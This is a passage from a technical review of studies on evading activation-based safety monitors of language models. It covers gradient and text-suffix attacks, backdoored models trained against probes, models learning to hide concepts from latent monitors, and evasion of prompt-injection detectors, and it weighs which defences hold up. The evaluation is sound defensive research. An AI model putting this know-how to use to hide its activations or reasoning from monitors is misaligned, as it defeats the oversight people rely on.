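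This attack evaded every type of monitor in the comparison. The MLP probe failed despite its nonlinear boundary, which is unsurprising because an attacker with full access can compute gradients through a nonlinear probe as easily as through a linear one. Generation-based probes, which read the model's answer, also failed, although Bailey and colleagues report that they were harder to evade than input-based probes.

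These results count against the idea that harmful behaviour requires activations along a single direction, at least for this model and this kind of behaviour. However, answering a harmful request is easy for a chat model. Evading the monitors lowered the model's performance on a harder task, writing SQL database queries.

Bailey and colleagues also attacked two versions of Llama trained to resist jailbreaks. One uses circuit breakers, a method that trains the model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Its developers had found it hard to jailbreak with embedding attacks, but Bailey and colleagues jailbroke it on 95% of the test requests without any obfuscation loss. The same vectors evaded many of the monitors they had trained on this model.

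Their explanation is that a model with circuit breakers has to detect harmful activations to scramble them, so it contains a kind of harmfulness detector, and an attack that evades this detector tends to evade an external one too. The generation-based probes still detected the attack, although their scores moved much closer to the benign range. With the obfuscation loss added, the attack evaded every monitor at a jailbreak rate above 75%.

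The other version had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its activations. The obfuscation attack again fooled every monitor on it, with a jailbreak rate above 60%. A defender should therefore test a probe on the exact model it will monitor, since safety training can make a probe work better or worse. For example, when the attack had no obfuscation loss, the Gaussian detector did much better on the circuit-breaker model than on the original Llama, probably because the training had made harmful activations more unusual.

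### Token attacks

The attacks with real text, in which the attacker had scores but no gradients, were less successful. Bailey and colleagues chose 20 harmful requests and searched for a separate suffix for each request and each probe. They also searched for a single text suffix that would work on many requests, but found none that evaded the probes.

The searches evaded every probe to some extent. The evasion was only partial against generation-based probes, and the jailbreak rate was lower than for embedding attacks. This is the main evidence that some probes resist attacks better than others, but it has two limits.

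The first is the sample of only 20 requests, where each request counts for five percentage points. If one probe caught 12 of the 20 attacks and another caught 8, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if the probes were equally good and the two samples independent. Bailey and colleagues compute their 95% confidence intervals by resampling, which understates the uncertainty when a probe catches nothing. Resampling 20 misses always gives 20 misses, so the interval shrinks to almost nothing unless the threshold changes. But a probe that catches 14% of such attacks on average would still miss all 20 about one time in 20.

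The other limit is the attacker's access. A probe may do better against the token attack only because a search without gradients is weak. These results don't show how a generation-based probe would fare against a text search with gradients, or one with a much larger budget.

There are still good reasons to expect generation-based probes to be harder to fool. The attacker has to keep the probe's score low over a whole answer, while the model processes its own harmful text as it writes. The attacker's suffix has to counteract the effect of that text from a growing distance. The attack also optimises the probe's score on harmful answers prepared in advance, which may differ from the answers the model writes.

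### The ranking in the 2026 version

The abstract of the 2026 version by Bailey and colleagues doesn't name the probe architectures that it calls more robust. According to a third-party summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, generation-based MLP probes were the most robust, but only against token attacks, and embedding attacks still defeated every monitor. The summary gives no recall figures for individual probes, so the size of the advantage remains unclear.

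Ranking generation-based classifiers above input-based ones agrees with the earlier version of the paper and with the mechanism just described. Ranking MLP above linear is less certain, because the two classifiers differ by less than one percentage point on ordinary jailbreaks when applied to the answer. The gap could be larger under attack, since the attacker has to find text that works against a more complicated boundary, but a defender shouldn't rely on this without knowing the figures and the sample size.

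### When an attack on one monitor fools another

An attacker may not know which monitor the defender uses. To see how much this matters, Bailey and colleagues took the vectors they had optimised against one monitor and tested them against the others.

| Monitor the attacker optimised against | Fools input-based probes? | Fools generation-based probes? | Fools the Gaussian detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
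| Input-based probe | Yes | No | No |
| Generation-based probe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaussian detector (input-based) | Yes | Much less | Yes |

An attack on a logistic regression probe also fooled MLP probes. Both classifiers learn from the same examples, so they probably separate the benign and harmful activations in that data with similar boundaries. The MLP probe can learn a curved boundary, but the training data provide no signal for curving it in regions without harmful examples.

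Attacks on generation-based probes transferred to input-based probes, but not the reverse. An attack that lowers the scores across a whole answer probably changes how the model represents the request, and that change is already present at the end of the prompt. An attack on an input-based probe only has to change the activations at that position, so the model may return to its usual harmful activations as it writes the answer.

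The relation between probes and outlier detectors is also one-sided, because attacks on the detector tend to evade the probe but not the reverse. Bailey and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which they call speculative. Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that benign ones are centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction, and that a linear probe flags any activation whose first coordinate is above 3. A harmful activation at (6, 0) triggers the probe. An attacker targeting only the probe might move the activation to (2, 10). This evades the probe but raises the squared distance from the benign mean from 36 to 104, which makes the activation easier for an outlier detector to flag. If the attacker instead lowers the detector's score, the activation moves towards (0, 0) and crosses the probe's boundary on the way.

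This picture doesn't fully apply in 4,096 dimensions. If benign activations were normally distributed there, with independent entries of variance 1, their squared distance from the mean would average 4,096 and would exceed about 4,310 in 1% of cases. An otherwise average activation could then lie 14 standard deviations from the mean along the probe's direction, adding 14² = 196 to its squared distance, without triggering the detector. A linear probe with a 1% FPR would flag anything beyond 2.3 standard deviations in that direction. Getting below the detector's threshold would therefore not be enough to evade the probe.

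The attack on the detector probably fools input-based probes because it minimises the detector's score, and so keeps pushing the activation towards the benign mean even after the activation has passed the threshold. Real activations are not distributed this neatly, but the calculation also suggests why a Gaussian detector could be an imprecise way to detect harm. Its score depends on thousands of directions, most of which are unrelated to harmfulness.

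A simpler possible explanation for the weak effect on generation-based probes is that the Gaussian detector read only the end of the prompt, so an attack on it did not need to control the activations of the answer.

### An attacker who trains the model

The backdoor experiments test this explanation and add the VAE. The attacker fine-tunes Llama to answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger phrase and refuse them otherwise. The defender trains new monitors only after this fine-tuning, without examples containing the trigger, so the attacker trains their own copies of the monitors alongside the model and optimises against those.

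In one version, Bailey and colleagues trained the model only against outlier detectors: a Gaussian detector on the prompt and a VAE on the answer. This model evaded input-based probes but only partly evaded generation-based ones. The attack covered the answer tokens this time, so which tokens the detector reads can't fully explain the weak effect. The researchers suggest that better outlier detectors on the answer might make such attacks transfer better.

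In the other version, they trained the model against both detectors and linear probes. It evaded all of them, and it also evaded MLP probes, although the attack had used no MLP. When the trigger was present, the model still answered harmful requests 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary backdoored model.

Linear probes took some extra work to fool because the harmfulness direction differs slightly between datasets. A model that evaded one logistic regression probe could still be caught by another trained on different data. Bailey and colleagues therefore trained the model against 48 linear probes at once and penalised any similarity between their directions. Retraining a linear probe on fresh data thus gives a defender some protection against an attacker who prepared for only one probe, but much less if the attacker prepared for many.

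One detector, TED, kept working after the attack on the other monitors, and the version applied to the answer even improved. TED, which other researchers designed to catch backdoors, is not differentiable, so the attacker can't use gradients through it. Its result is weak evidence of robustness because Bailey and colleagues never optimised against it, and they expect that an attack on a differentiable substitute would succeed.

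### Choosing one probe or a pair

A defender who can run only one of these monitors should choose a generation-based probe with logistic regression or an MLP. It catches more ordinary jailbreaks than an input-based probe, attacks on input-based probes and on the Gaussian detector mostly fail against it, and text attacks only partly evade it. But it can't raise an alarm before the model has begun to answer.

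A second probe adds little security if attacks on the first also fool it, as is the case for most of the obvious pairs. For example, adding an MLP probe to a linear one on the same tokens helps little. Adding an input-based probe to a generation-based one can give earlier warning of ordinary misuse, but an attacker who evades the generation-based probe will usually evade both.

The most promising pair is a generation-based probe and an outlier detector, because an attack on either one leaves the other largely working. The Paper Notes summary of Bailey and colleagues also recommends combining the two kinds of monitor. It is much more doubtful that the pair would withstand an attacker who knows about both. The harmfulness experiments did not test this for embedding attacks, because they attacked each monitor separately. In the backdoor experiments, an attacker who controlled the training beat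 both kinds at once with almost no loss of harmful behaviour.

To be sure that the two monitors together flag at most 1% of benign requests, the defender could allow each of them 0.5%, but this lowers the recall of both. Adding the outlier detector is then not worthwhile if it catches little. In another backdoor test, where the trigger made the model print a fixed hostile sentence, outlier detectors applied to the start of the answer did no better than chance, and the VAE performed poorly on the prompt too.

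### Attention probes

None of the attacks described so far involved an attention probe, and no published attack appears to use gradients through one. This is a serious gap because attention probes are among the best on ordinary text and, judging by the formula, a single token with a high weight and a low value could defeat them.

The closest test does not use gradients through the probe. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to evade a fixed probe. The model writes several answers to each harmful request, and the training rewards answers that are harmful and useful but score low on the probe. This attacker can change the model's weights, so it has more power than someone who only writes prompts, but it learns about the probe only through its scores.

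They removed the safety training from three models and then ran this attack on them. The table shows the evasion rate, which is the share of harmful cases that the probe misses at a 1% false positive rate. It also shows the StrongREJECT grade of the answers, from 1 (useless) to 5 (fully harmful and useful).

| Model | Linear probe, mean-pooled: evasion | Grade | Attention probe: evasion | Grade |
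|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 3.85 | 2% | 4.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 2.8 | 1% | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 82% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 4.5 |

The attention probe looks far better than the linear one. Llama 2 and Qwen kept giving harmful answers, and the probe kept detecting them. Llama 3's answers had become almost worthless, so that run can't show whether a useful harmful answer would have evaded the probe.

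A nonlinear classifier on each token did not bring the same benefit. On Llama 2 with mean pooling, the evasion rate was 89% for MLP probes and 59% for linear ones. The order reversed when Gupta and Jenner used the median of the token scores instead, with 56% for the MLP probe and 69% for the linear one. They conclude that combining the evidence across tokens matters more than the classifier applied to each token. These results are also a reason for caution about the claim that MLP probes are more robust than linear ones, although Gupta and Jenner's attack differs a lot from the text search of Bailey and colleagues.

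The attention probe may have succeeded partly because it was hard for the training to make progress against it. The reward depended only on whether a score was above a threshold. If the probe flags every answer the model tries for a given request, the probe's part of the reward is the same for each answer and gives the training no signal for evading the probe. With a mean over token scores, the model can earn partial credit by getting some tokens below the threshold. Gupta and Jenner changed the threshold in stages to reduce this problem, but such a search could still stall where a gradient attack would not. The softmax weights in an attention probe are smooth, so a gradient-based attacker can use the score to work out which way to move even when the probe classifies the answer as harmful with certainty.

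## Single attacks with full access against max-pooled, multi-layer and ensembled probes

Bailey and colleagues also attacked max-pooled detectors using the detectors' gradients. They switched from detecting harmfulness to detecting when Gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, was writing SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL makes a good test because researchers can run the code to see whether it works.

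### Hiding SQL from a max-pooled detector

Two of the four detectors read the model's activations directly. One was a linear probe trained by logistic regression and the other an MLP probe. The remaining two read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activation h, it computes

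f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature strengths and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of f at zero. The SAEs in this experiment come from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Their σ leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each activation becomes 16,384 features, and researchers hope many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as SQL code.

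The SAE probe applies logistic regression to all 16,384 features. The raw-feature detector uses the strongest activation among 30 features as its score, with no fitted classifier. Bailey and colleagues picked the 30 features for each layer with the help of an automatic labeling tool, choosing ones that tend to be active on SQL.

All four detectors scored every token of the answer at each of the model's 26 layers and pooled the scores in the same way:

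S = (max_j s_1,j + … + max_j s_26,j) / 26

where s_l,j is the score of token j at layer l. Each layer contributes its highest token score. An attacker therefore can't offset a high-scoring token with low-scoring ones in the same layer, but can still offset a high-scoring layer with a low-scoring one.

Bailey and colleagues then ran an embedding attack. For each detector, they optimised one sequence of vectors that could be appended to any request for SQL. They checked the answers by hand, and almost all contained SQL, but the detectors' recall at 1% FPR fell to near zero.

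For the raw-feature detector, this drop is hard to interpret. Before the attack, it caught 100% of the SQL at 2% FPR, but for 1% FPR the paper gives 0% in one place and 91% in another. A jump from 0% to 100% can happen when a few benign texts score higher than all the SQL. Suppose 15 out of 1,000 do. At 1% FPR, the defender can flag at most 10 benign texts, so the threshold must be above all the SQL and recall is 0%. At 2% FPR, the defender can flag 20, so the threshold can drop below all 15 and recall can reach 100%.

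If recall at 1% FPR was already zero before the attack, recall after it can't show whether the attack had an effect. The features themselves are better evidence. In an example from Bailey and colleagues, features that are active on ordinary SQL stay inactive on SQL the model wrote under attack.

### How much max pooling helped

Max pooling alone did not stop this attacker. The strict maximum could have stalled the search through gradient masking, but the attack succeeded anyway.

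It is less clear whether max pooling made the attack harder, because Bailey and colleagues did not attack a mean-pooled version of the same detectors for comparison. SQL is also an unfavourable case for max pooling, since nearly every token of the answer carries the signal. A long answer that is harmless except for one dangerous paragraph would be a better test.

Averaging over layers might have let the attacker cancel positive scores in most layers with a very negative score in one. If scores have no lower bound, 25 layers with a maximum of +2 and one layer with a maximum of −50 average to zero. The attacker would have to push every token's score in that one layer down to −50 or below, which is demanding but might be easier than hiding the signal in the other 25. This can't work against the raw-feature detector because SAE features are never negative, so its average can only come close to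 zero if the SQL features are nearly inactive in most layers.

### The obfuscation tax

The SQL that the model wrote under attack was often wrong. Bailey and colleagues measured this with 210 questions from the SQLEval benchmark. They ran each of the model's queries on a real database and counted it as correct if it returned the same entries as a reference query, even if the two queries looked quite different.

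They then ran new attacks against detectors that averaged over only the first n of the 26 layers, for different values of n. The more layers the attacker had to evade, the fewer queries were correct. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlations between the number of layers and two measures: the share of correct queries and the detector's recall.

| Detector | Correlation with correct queries | Correlation with recall |
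|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | −0.88 to −0.70 | −0.44 to 0.33 |
| MLP probe on activations | −0.82 to −0.57 | −0.28 to 0.41 |
| Raw SAE features | −0.88 to −0.77 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| Linear probe on SAE features | −0.92 to −0.80 | 0.34 to 0.71 |

All the intervals in the middle column are well below zero, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. They don't show how large the decline is, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A drop from 50% to 45% correct could produce the same correlation as a drop from 50% to 5%.

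In the right-hand column, only the linear probe on SAE features caught more of the SQL as the number of layers grew. Extra layers had no clear effect on recall for the other three detectors. The main effect of reading more layers was to make the attacker's SQL worse.

The number of layers may not be the cause. The detectors always read the earliest n layers, so a larger n also brings in later ones. Late in the model, an activation has to determine the next token, so it may be harder to hide SQL there without making the SQL worse. If so, a defender might force the same loss in SQL quality by reading just a few late layers. An experiment that varied the position of the layers but kept their number fixed could settle this.

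Performance fell slightly more under attacks on the SAE-based detectors. Bailey and colleagues suggest that these detectors may cover more of the features the model needs to write SQL, so suppressing those features does more damage. They rightly warn against generalising from one case, since the intervals overlap and another explanation is possible. Inactive SAE features pass no gradient, so the search cannot use gradients to find those that would lower the score if activated. It may therefore reach a cruder solution that disturbs the model more.

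### Shared machinery or a weak attack?

A defender can rely on the obfuscation tax only if it comes from the model and not from a poor attack. If the model writes good SQL using the same parts of the activation that the detector uses, any attacker has to damage them to evade detection. If the attack's search was not good enough, the tax will shrink as attacks improve.

The attack may have been weaker than it could be. It trained the vectors to reproduce the reference SQL token by token rather than to produce queries that return the right entries. The training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, and a single sequence of vectors had to work for all of them. An attacker who tailored the vectors to one question might lose much less performance.

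Another experiment by Bailey and colleagues suggests that there is a limit to how far an attack can change a model's activations without changing its output. They looked for vectors that would leave the output of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged but turn its activations as far as possible from their usual direction, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles). Activations from two unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.3. By the time the attack had reduced the similarity to that level, the model was writing mostly incoherent text. This is a much harder goal than evading a probe, though, and Bailey and colleagues think a better search might get further.

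Increasing the attacker's budget would be the most direct way to decide between the two explanations. If the share of correct queries levels off below its normal value, the task and the signal probably rely on some of the same computations, but if it keeps rising, the original attack was weak.

Attackers who retrain the model appear to lose less performance. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) and *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) both trained models to hide chosen concepts from probes that the models had not encountered in training, and both report only small losses on general benchmarks. But these benchmarks test skills such as school mathematics and factual knowledge, whereas the SQL experiment measured how well the model performed the activity it was hiding. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also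 supplied the text that the probe read, so their model never had to do a difficult task and hide it at the same time. McGuinness and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found that their model assigned similar probabilities to deceptive and harmful text whether or not it was hiding those concepts, although predicting such text is much easier than writing a query that works.

### Why harmful requests may escape the tax

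The attacker lost little by evading the probes in the harmfulness experiments, perhaps because answering a harmful request is easier than writing SQL. To answer such a request, the model often only has to recall information, which it can word in many ways, whereas one wrong condition can ruin a SQL query.

StrongREJECT may also miss a loss of ability caused by the attack. It grades an answer from its text and doesn't test whether the instructions work, so a recipe with the wrong quantities could still score high. Bailey and colleagues chose SQL partly because the model's StrongREJECT scores were already near the maximum, so a moderate loss of ability would be hard to see. They also mention that StrongREJECT's developers found a similar loss with some ordinary jailbreaks.

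Even a small loss of accuracy from hiding could matter for long tasks. Suppose hiding lowers the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 80%. The attacker would hardly notice on a single question, but the chance of getting all ten steps of a task right would fall from 35% to 11%. An attacker who can check the result could make up for this with about three times as many attempts, but each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

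### Fifty-two probes on an image classifier

A defender might hope that if an attack fools the probe on one layer, probes on other layers will still detect it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an image classifier on this idea by combining the predictions of linear probes on many layers. They had noticed that standard attacks change a network's final answer but affect the probes on intermediate layers much less.

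Bailey and colleagues tested whether this holds when the attacker targets the probes too. They fine-tuned ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained 52 linear probes at different depths to predict the image's class. They then attacked 100 images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, to make the network assign them all to the same wrong class.

When the attack targeted only the network's output, the probes on early layers kept most of their accuracy because nothing in the attack pushed their scores in the wrong direction. The probes on later layers lost more. When the attack also targeted the probes' averaged predictions, the accuracy of most of the 52 probes fell to zero. Bailey and colleagues cite two other groups that attacked the average of all the probes in this kind of classifier and fooled the whole ensemble.

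The image attack is easier than an obfuscation attack in one respect, because the attacker wants the network and the probes to give the same wrong answer, so fooling one helps fool the other. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a language model also has to keep the probes from detecting it, and those two goals may conflict. The ResNet result is therefore good evidence that probing many layers doesn't provide many independent checks, but it isn't evidence about the obfuscation tax.

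It also leaves open what would happen if the defender raised an alarm whenever any probe disagreed with the network's output. A few probes may still give the right class after the attack. But the early probes are also less accurate on clean images, so they would often cause false alarms.

### Attackers who train against several monitors

Combining different kinds of monitor does not protect a defender if the attacker controls the model's training. Bailey and colleagues trained a backdoored model against outlier detectors and linear probes. The model evaded both with almost no loss of harmful behaviour, and the share of clean inputs that led to harmful answers rose only from 0.64% to 0.96%.

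The attack appears to reduce performance very little, partly because the experiment included only versions that did about as well on the backdoor task as ordinary training. Still, an attack within this limit could evade both kinds of monitor. The task was again to answer harmful requests, so the experiment might have missed a larger loss of performance on more difficult behaviour.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data, without optimising against any monitor, seems to face a trade-off between stealth and reliability. Using fewer examples or a more complex trigger made the backdoor harder for outlier detectors to notice but also less reliable. In some cases, the backdoor evaded every detector tested and still worked more than half the time.

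Lyons Keenan and colleagues obtained a similar result for a probe combined with an outlier detector. Their first model evaded the probes, but a Gaussian detector flagged 99.3% of its attempts. They then trained another model with an added penalty for unusual activations, and it evaded both the probes and the detector. Its changes to its activations were also smaller and better targeted at the probe. An outlier detector is therefore useful against attackers who have not prepared for it, but a test in which nobody tries to evade it can easily overstate its value.

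They also trained separate models against linear, MLP and attention probes. Each model evaded new probes of the type it had trained against and mostly failed against the other two types. Attention probes had held up well in Gupta and Jenner's reinforcement-learning attack, but they failed here, where the training used gradients through the probe. The concepts were simple, such as a language or a school subject, and the attacker changed the model's weights, so an input attack on a harmfulness probe might turn out differently.

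The same experiment seems to favour an ensemble of all three probe types, since each model would have evaded only one member. Lyons Keenan and colleagues doubt that such an ensemble would resist evasion. When prompted, models not trained for evasion shifted their activations slightly in the direction that helps evade the probes, and artificially enlarging this shift defeated all three types. They suspect that their own training method caused evasion to transfer poorly between types.

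### Flagging when any detector fires

In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested an ensemble of four outlier detectors that raises an alarm when any one of them does. One checks for unusual positions along the main directions in which benign data vary, two are autoencoders that flag patterns they reconstruct poorly, and the last uses the same kind of distance as the Gaussian detector. In the main experiments, the detectors used the model's attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) at a single layer.

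The attacker fine-tuned a backdoored model so that its attention patterns on harmful inputs resembled those on benign ones. On the first of two datasets, the ensemble's accuracy under this attack ranged from 69% to 99% across five models and averaged about 90%. Llama-3-8B had the largest drop, from 100% to 69%.

Chaudhary and Barez argue that an attacker who hides from one type of detector becomes more visible to another. On Llama-3-8B, for example, one detector caught 34% of the harmful cases before the attack and 100% afterwards. If this were true in general, it would be the best argument for the any-detector rule, because the attacker could never evade all the detectors at once.

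Chaudhary and Barez's experiments don't establish that their ensemble would withstand an attacker with full access. They assume an attacker who knows roughly what the monitors look for but not how they work. Each attack in their main results targets either the similarity of the attention patterns or one of the autoencoders, rather than all four detectors together. An attacker with full access could optimise against whichever detector currently has the highest score relative to its threshold. Bailey and colleagues' joint backdoor attack makes it doubtful that the ensemble would withstand this.

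The thresholds are also much looser than those in the other studies. On the first dataset, each detector flags anything that scores more than two standard deviations above the benign average. If benign scores followed a normal distribution, each detector would flag 2.3% of benign cases, and four independent detectors would together flag about 9%. For the second dataset, Chaudhary and Barez lowered the threshold to half a standard deviation, which would raise these rates to 31% for each detector and 77% for the ensemble. These figures are rough because real scores are neither normally distributed nor independent. Still, a defender who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would need far stricter thresholds and would catch less.

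### Secret and randomised probes

A defender could also keep the probe secret, so that an attacker with full access to the model would still have to guess what the probe looks like. Bailey and colleagues tested this in their backdoor experiments, where the defender trained the probe last, and the attacker still succeeded.

McGuinness and colleagues likewise trained their safety probes after the model was complete. Ensembles of probes on four or eight layers were more robust than a single probe but still lost a substantial part of their recall. MLP and attention probes also did better than a linear probe but did not stop the evasion. Lyons Keenan and colleagues refitted their probes to the altered model, but this raised recall to only about 15% when the model was evading detection.

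Secrecy may help more against an attacker who can only choose the input, depending on what the defender keeps secret. Hiding the type of classifier achieves little, judging by how attacks transferred between probes. Hiding which tokens the probe reads is more useful, but an attacker who doesn't know which ones it reads can target the answer, which usually fools probes that read the input too.

The defender can also train a pool of probes and pick one at random for each request, so that even an attacker who knows the whole pool can't tell which one they will face. Suppose the pool has ten probes and an attack evades eight. The defender then catches each request with a probability of 20%, and the chance of at least one alarm over ten requests is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Running all ten probes and flagging on any one would catch the first request. Probes use so little compute that the defender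 saves little by running only one, but picking at random avoids adding up the false alarms of all ten.

Randomness also makes it harder for an attacker to learn from being blocked, since the same input may pass one time and fail the next. But it does little to stop an attacker with full access to the pool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed for image classifiers that an attacker can account for a defence's randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. With only ten probes, the attacker can compute the average exactly. Randomising would then help only if no input evades most of the pool and still produces the harmful answer, and in that case flagging an input whenever any probe fires would work too.

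## Probes retrained after each attack

A defender who discovers an attack can add the activations it produces to the training data and retrain the probe, which is quick because probes are small. If there are only a few ways to hide harmful behaviour, the defender will soon cover them all, but if there are very many, each retraining only stops the attack that prompted it.

Researchers can test this with a repeated game in which every round has three steps:

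1. The attacker searches for an input that makes the model answer harmful requests while the current probe scores the activations as harmless.
2. The defender adds the activations from this attack to those from all earlier attacks.
3. The defender retrains the probe to tell the whole collection from benign activations, and the attacker starts again against the new probe.

The figures that matter are the jailbreak rate and the probe's recall on the newest attack, measured before the defender trains the probe on that attack. High recall on old attacks shows only that the probe can fit its training data.

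### Seventy rounds on Llama-3

Bailey and colleagues ran this game for more than 70 rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker had full access to the model and the current probe, and in each round optimised one sequence of embedding vectors that had to work for every harmful request. The defender used input-based probes.

A single linear probe may not have the capacity to detect many different attacks at once, because they may move the harmful activations to opposite sides of the benign cluster. Bailey and colleagues therefore tried an MLP probe and an ensemble of mean-difference probes. To extend the ensemble after an attack, the defender takes the average activation under that attack and subtracts the average benign activation. The result is a new direction. After k rounds, the ensemble scores an activation h as

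score = max( cos(h, d_1), …, cos(h, d_k) )

where d_1 to d_k are the directions collected so far and cos is the cosine similarity. This is a form of the any-probe rule.

After 70 rounds, both probes caught all the earlier attacks, but the attacker could still evade the latest version of each. The final attack produced scores as low as those of benign text. Lack of capacity doesn't explain this, at least for the MLP probe, which gave consistently high scores to all the old attacks at once.

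The jailbreak rate against the MLP probe stayed high throughout. Against the ensemble, it fluctuated more and levelled off at an average of about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that their search sometimes failed by chance and that the ensemble has no deeper advantage. Alternatively, avoiding dozens of directions at once may damage the harmful answers. A 50% rate is still not very reassuring for the defender, because an attacker can discard a poor result and search again, and an attack that works on half of all harmful requests is very useful.

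Bailey and colleagues also plotted the activations at one layer in two dimensions. The attacked activations move around inside the cluster of benign ones from round to round. The retrained probes still separated harmful activations from benign ones every time, so each attack must have left a trace in directions that the plot doesn't show. Retraining let the defender find each trace after the attack, but not predict where the next one would be.

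The experiment is strong evidence against one kind of probe under one kind of attack. The results might differ for generation-based probes, which were harder to evade in the single attacks, or for max-pooled and attention probes. An attacker limited to real text might also run out of options sooner than one who can use any embedding vectors. A repeated game on a harder task, such as writing SQL, could show whether the obfuscation tax grows from round to round.

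### How a shortage of attacks would show

Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign that the defender was improving, but they can't rule out that many more rounds of attack and retraining would produce a robust probe. Working out what the data would look like if the attacker were running out of options would help test this possibility.

Suppose harmful behaviour can hide in K separate regions of activation space, and each retraining closes one of them. An attacker who can always find an open region will succeed in every round until all K are closed. Recall on the newest attack would stay near zero until then, so 70 successes in a row would show only that K is greater than 70.

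The number of searches the attacker needs could give an earlier warning. If each round closes one of the K regions and each search ends in a region at random, the chance that a search ends in an open region after t rounds is (K − t)/K, so the attacker needs K/(K − t) searches on average. With 100 regions, this is 1.1 searches after 10 rounds and 3.3 after 70. With 1,000 regions, it is still 1.1 after 70 rounds.

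The results against the ensemble don't fit the case of 100 regions well. If attacks failed because of closed regions, the share of failed searches would rise steadily, from 10% after 10 rounds to 70% after 70. A jailbreak rate that levels off fits better with a constant chance of failure, as Bailey and colleagues suspect. This is only weak evidence because the rate is noisy and the random-search model is crude. Gradients steer a search away from closed regions, so even the attacker's effort might stay low until few regions remain.

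To measure coverage, a defender could also run many new attacks against the original probe, keep them out of training, and count how many the latest probe catches. If it catches nearly all of them, retraining has covered most of the attacks that this search method finds against the original probe. An attacker who targets the latest probe may still find others, so the defender needs to run both tests.

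### Retraining a detector of injected instructions

*Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Jahed and Alouani, 2026) reports a result more favourable to the defender. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read while working for someone else. Jahed and Alouani studied a detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues had designed, which uses linear probes on five layers. It relies on the idea that a model's activations shift in a recognisable way when the model starts to follow an injected instruction.

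Jahed and Alouani first attacked the original probes. They used the gradients of the model and the probes to find a text suffix meant to work on thousands of injections. This is a token attack, so someone could place the suffix in a real document. One suffix evaded all five probes at once in 93.91% of cases on Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, and the rate on Llama-3-8B was 99.63%. Flagging a text whenever any of the five probes fired would therefore have caught few of these attacks.

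Jahed and Alouani applied the defence only to Phi-3. They generated suffixes from different starting points to attack the original probes and reserved some for testing. They appended the others at random to texts with injected instructions, recorded the activations and retrained the probes on these together with ordinary clean and poisoned examples. For comparison, they trained a second set of probes without suffixes. Instead, they altered the activations of poisoned texts directly, by small amounts chosen to mislead the probes.

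The table shows results for the original probes and both retrained versions. "Majority" means at least three of the five probes flagged the text. For the attacks, the table gives the lowest and highest figures among ten suffixes the probes had not seen in training.

| Share of texts flagged | Original probes | Retrained on altered activations | Retrained on suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, majority (false alarms) | 5.7% | 81.6% | 14.8% |
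| Injection without a suffix, majority | 99.7% | almost 100% | 99.5% |
| Injection with a new suffix, majority | 0.1–1.6% | 49–94% | 99–100% |
| Injection with a new suffix, all five probes | 0–0.2% | 1–49% | 80–99% |

The probes retrained on suffixes caught between 80% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the suffix and the rule. Jahed and Alouani tried to find new suffixes that would evade the retrained probes and report that this was very difficult, even from several starting points.

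### Why the two results may not conflict

Most of the evidence for this defence comes from suffixes that the attacker made against the old probes. Bailey and colleagues' defender also caught every attack made against old probes, but still lost to the next attack. Jahed and Alouani's test is somewhat harder because the suffixes were not in their probes' training data. It shows that this search method tends to produce similar activations each time. But the test measures how well the new probes cover suffixes from this method, without letting the attacker respond to those probes.

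Only the direct attacks on the retrained probes test whether an attacker can adapt to the retraining. For these attacks, Jahed and Alouani don't report the success rate, the number of attempts or how long the search ran, so "very difficult" could mean that the attacker failed in three short attempts or in three hundred long ones.

The search method is another reason to doubt the result. Jahed and Alouani adapted a standard gradient-guided search that replaces tokens in a suffix of fixed length. Bailey and colleagues had failed with the same standard method before succeeding with a more flexible one. If the direct attacks relied on the standard search, as appears likely, they may have failed because the search was weak rather than because the probes were robust. A defender should check that at least one other method also fails before relying on the result.

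The retrained probes may also have learned to recognise the suffix instead of the injected instruction. In the training data, only poisoned texts appear to have had suffixes. If so, a probe could do well by detecting the suffix and ignoring the rest of the text. Such a probe would still be useful against attackers who use this kind of suffix, but it might miss an injection reworded to evade it. Jahed and Alouani could check this by adding the same suffixes to clean texts and counting the false alarms.

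### The price on clean text

Jahed and Alouani say that performance on clean text was maintained, but under majority voting it fell from 94.32% to 85.25%, so the false alarm rate rose from 5.7% to 14.8%. Most of the other studies measure recall at a 1% false alarm rate, about fifteen times lower, so their results are not directly comparable with these detection rates. The retrained probes would catch fewer attacks at a stricter threshold, but the paper's figures don't show how many.

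Much of the increase seems to come from one bad probe. After retraining, the probe on the earliest layer flagged all but 0.16% of clean texts, so a majority of the five probes usually required only two of the other four to agree. Removing the bad probe and requiring three of the remaining four would reduce false alarms. It would also still catch at least 80% of the attacks for every test suffix, because at least that many triggered all four. The defender would lose little by removing this probe, since the original probe on that layer detected only 57% of injections even without an attack.

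### Whether the injected instruction still worked

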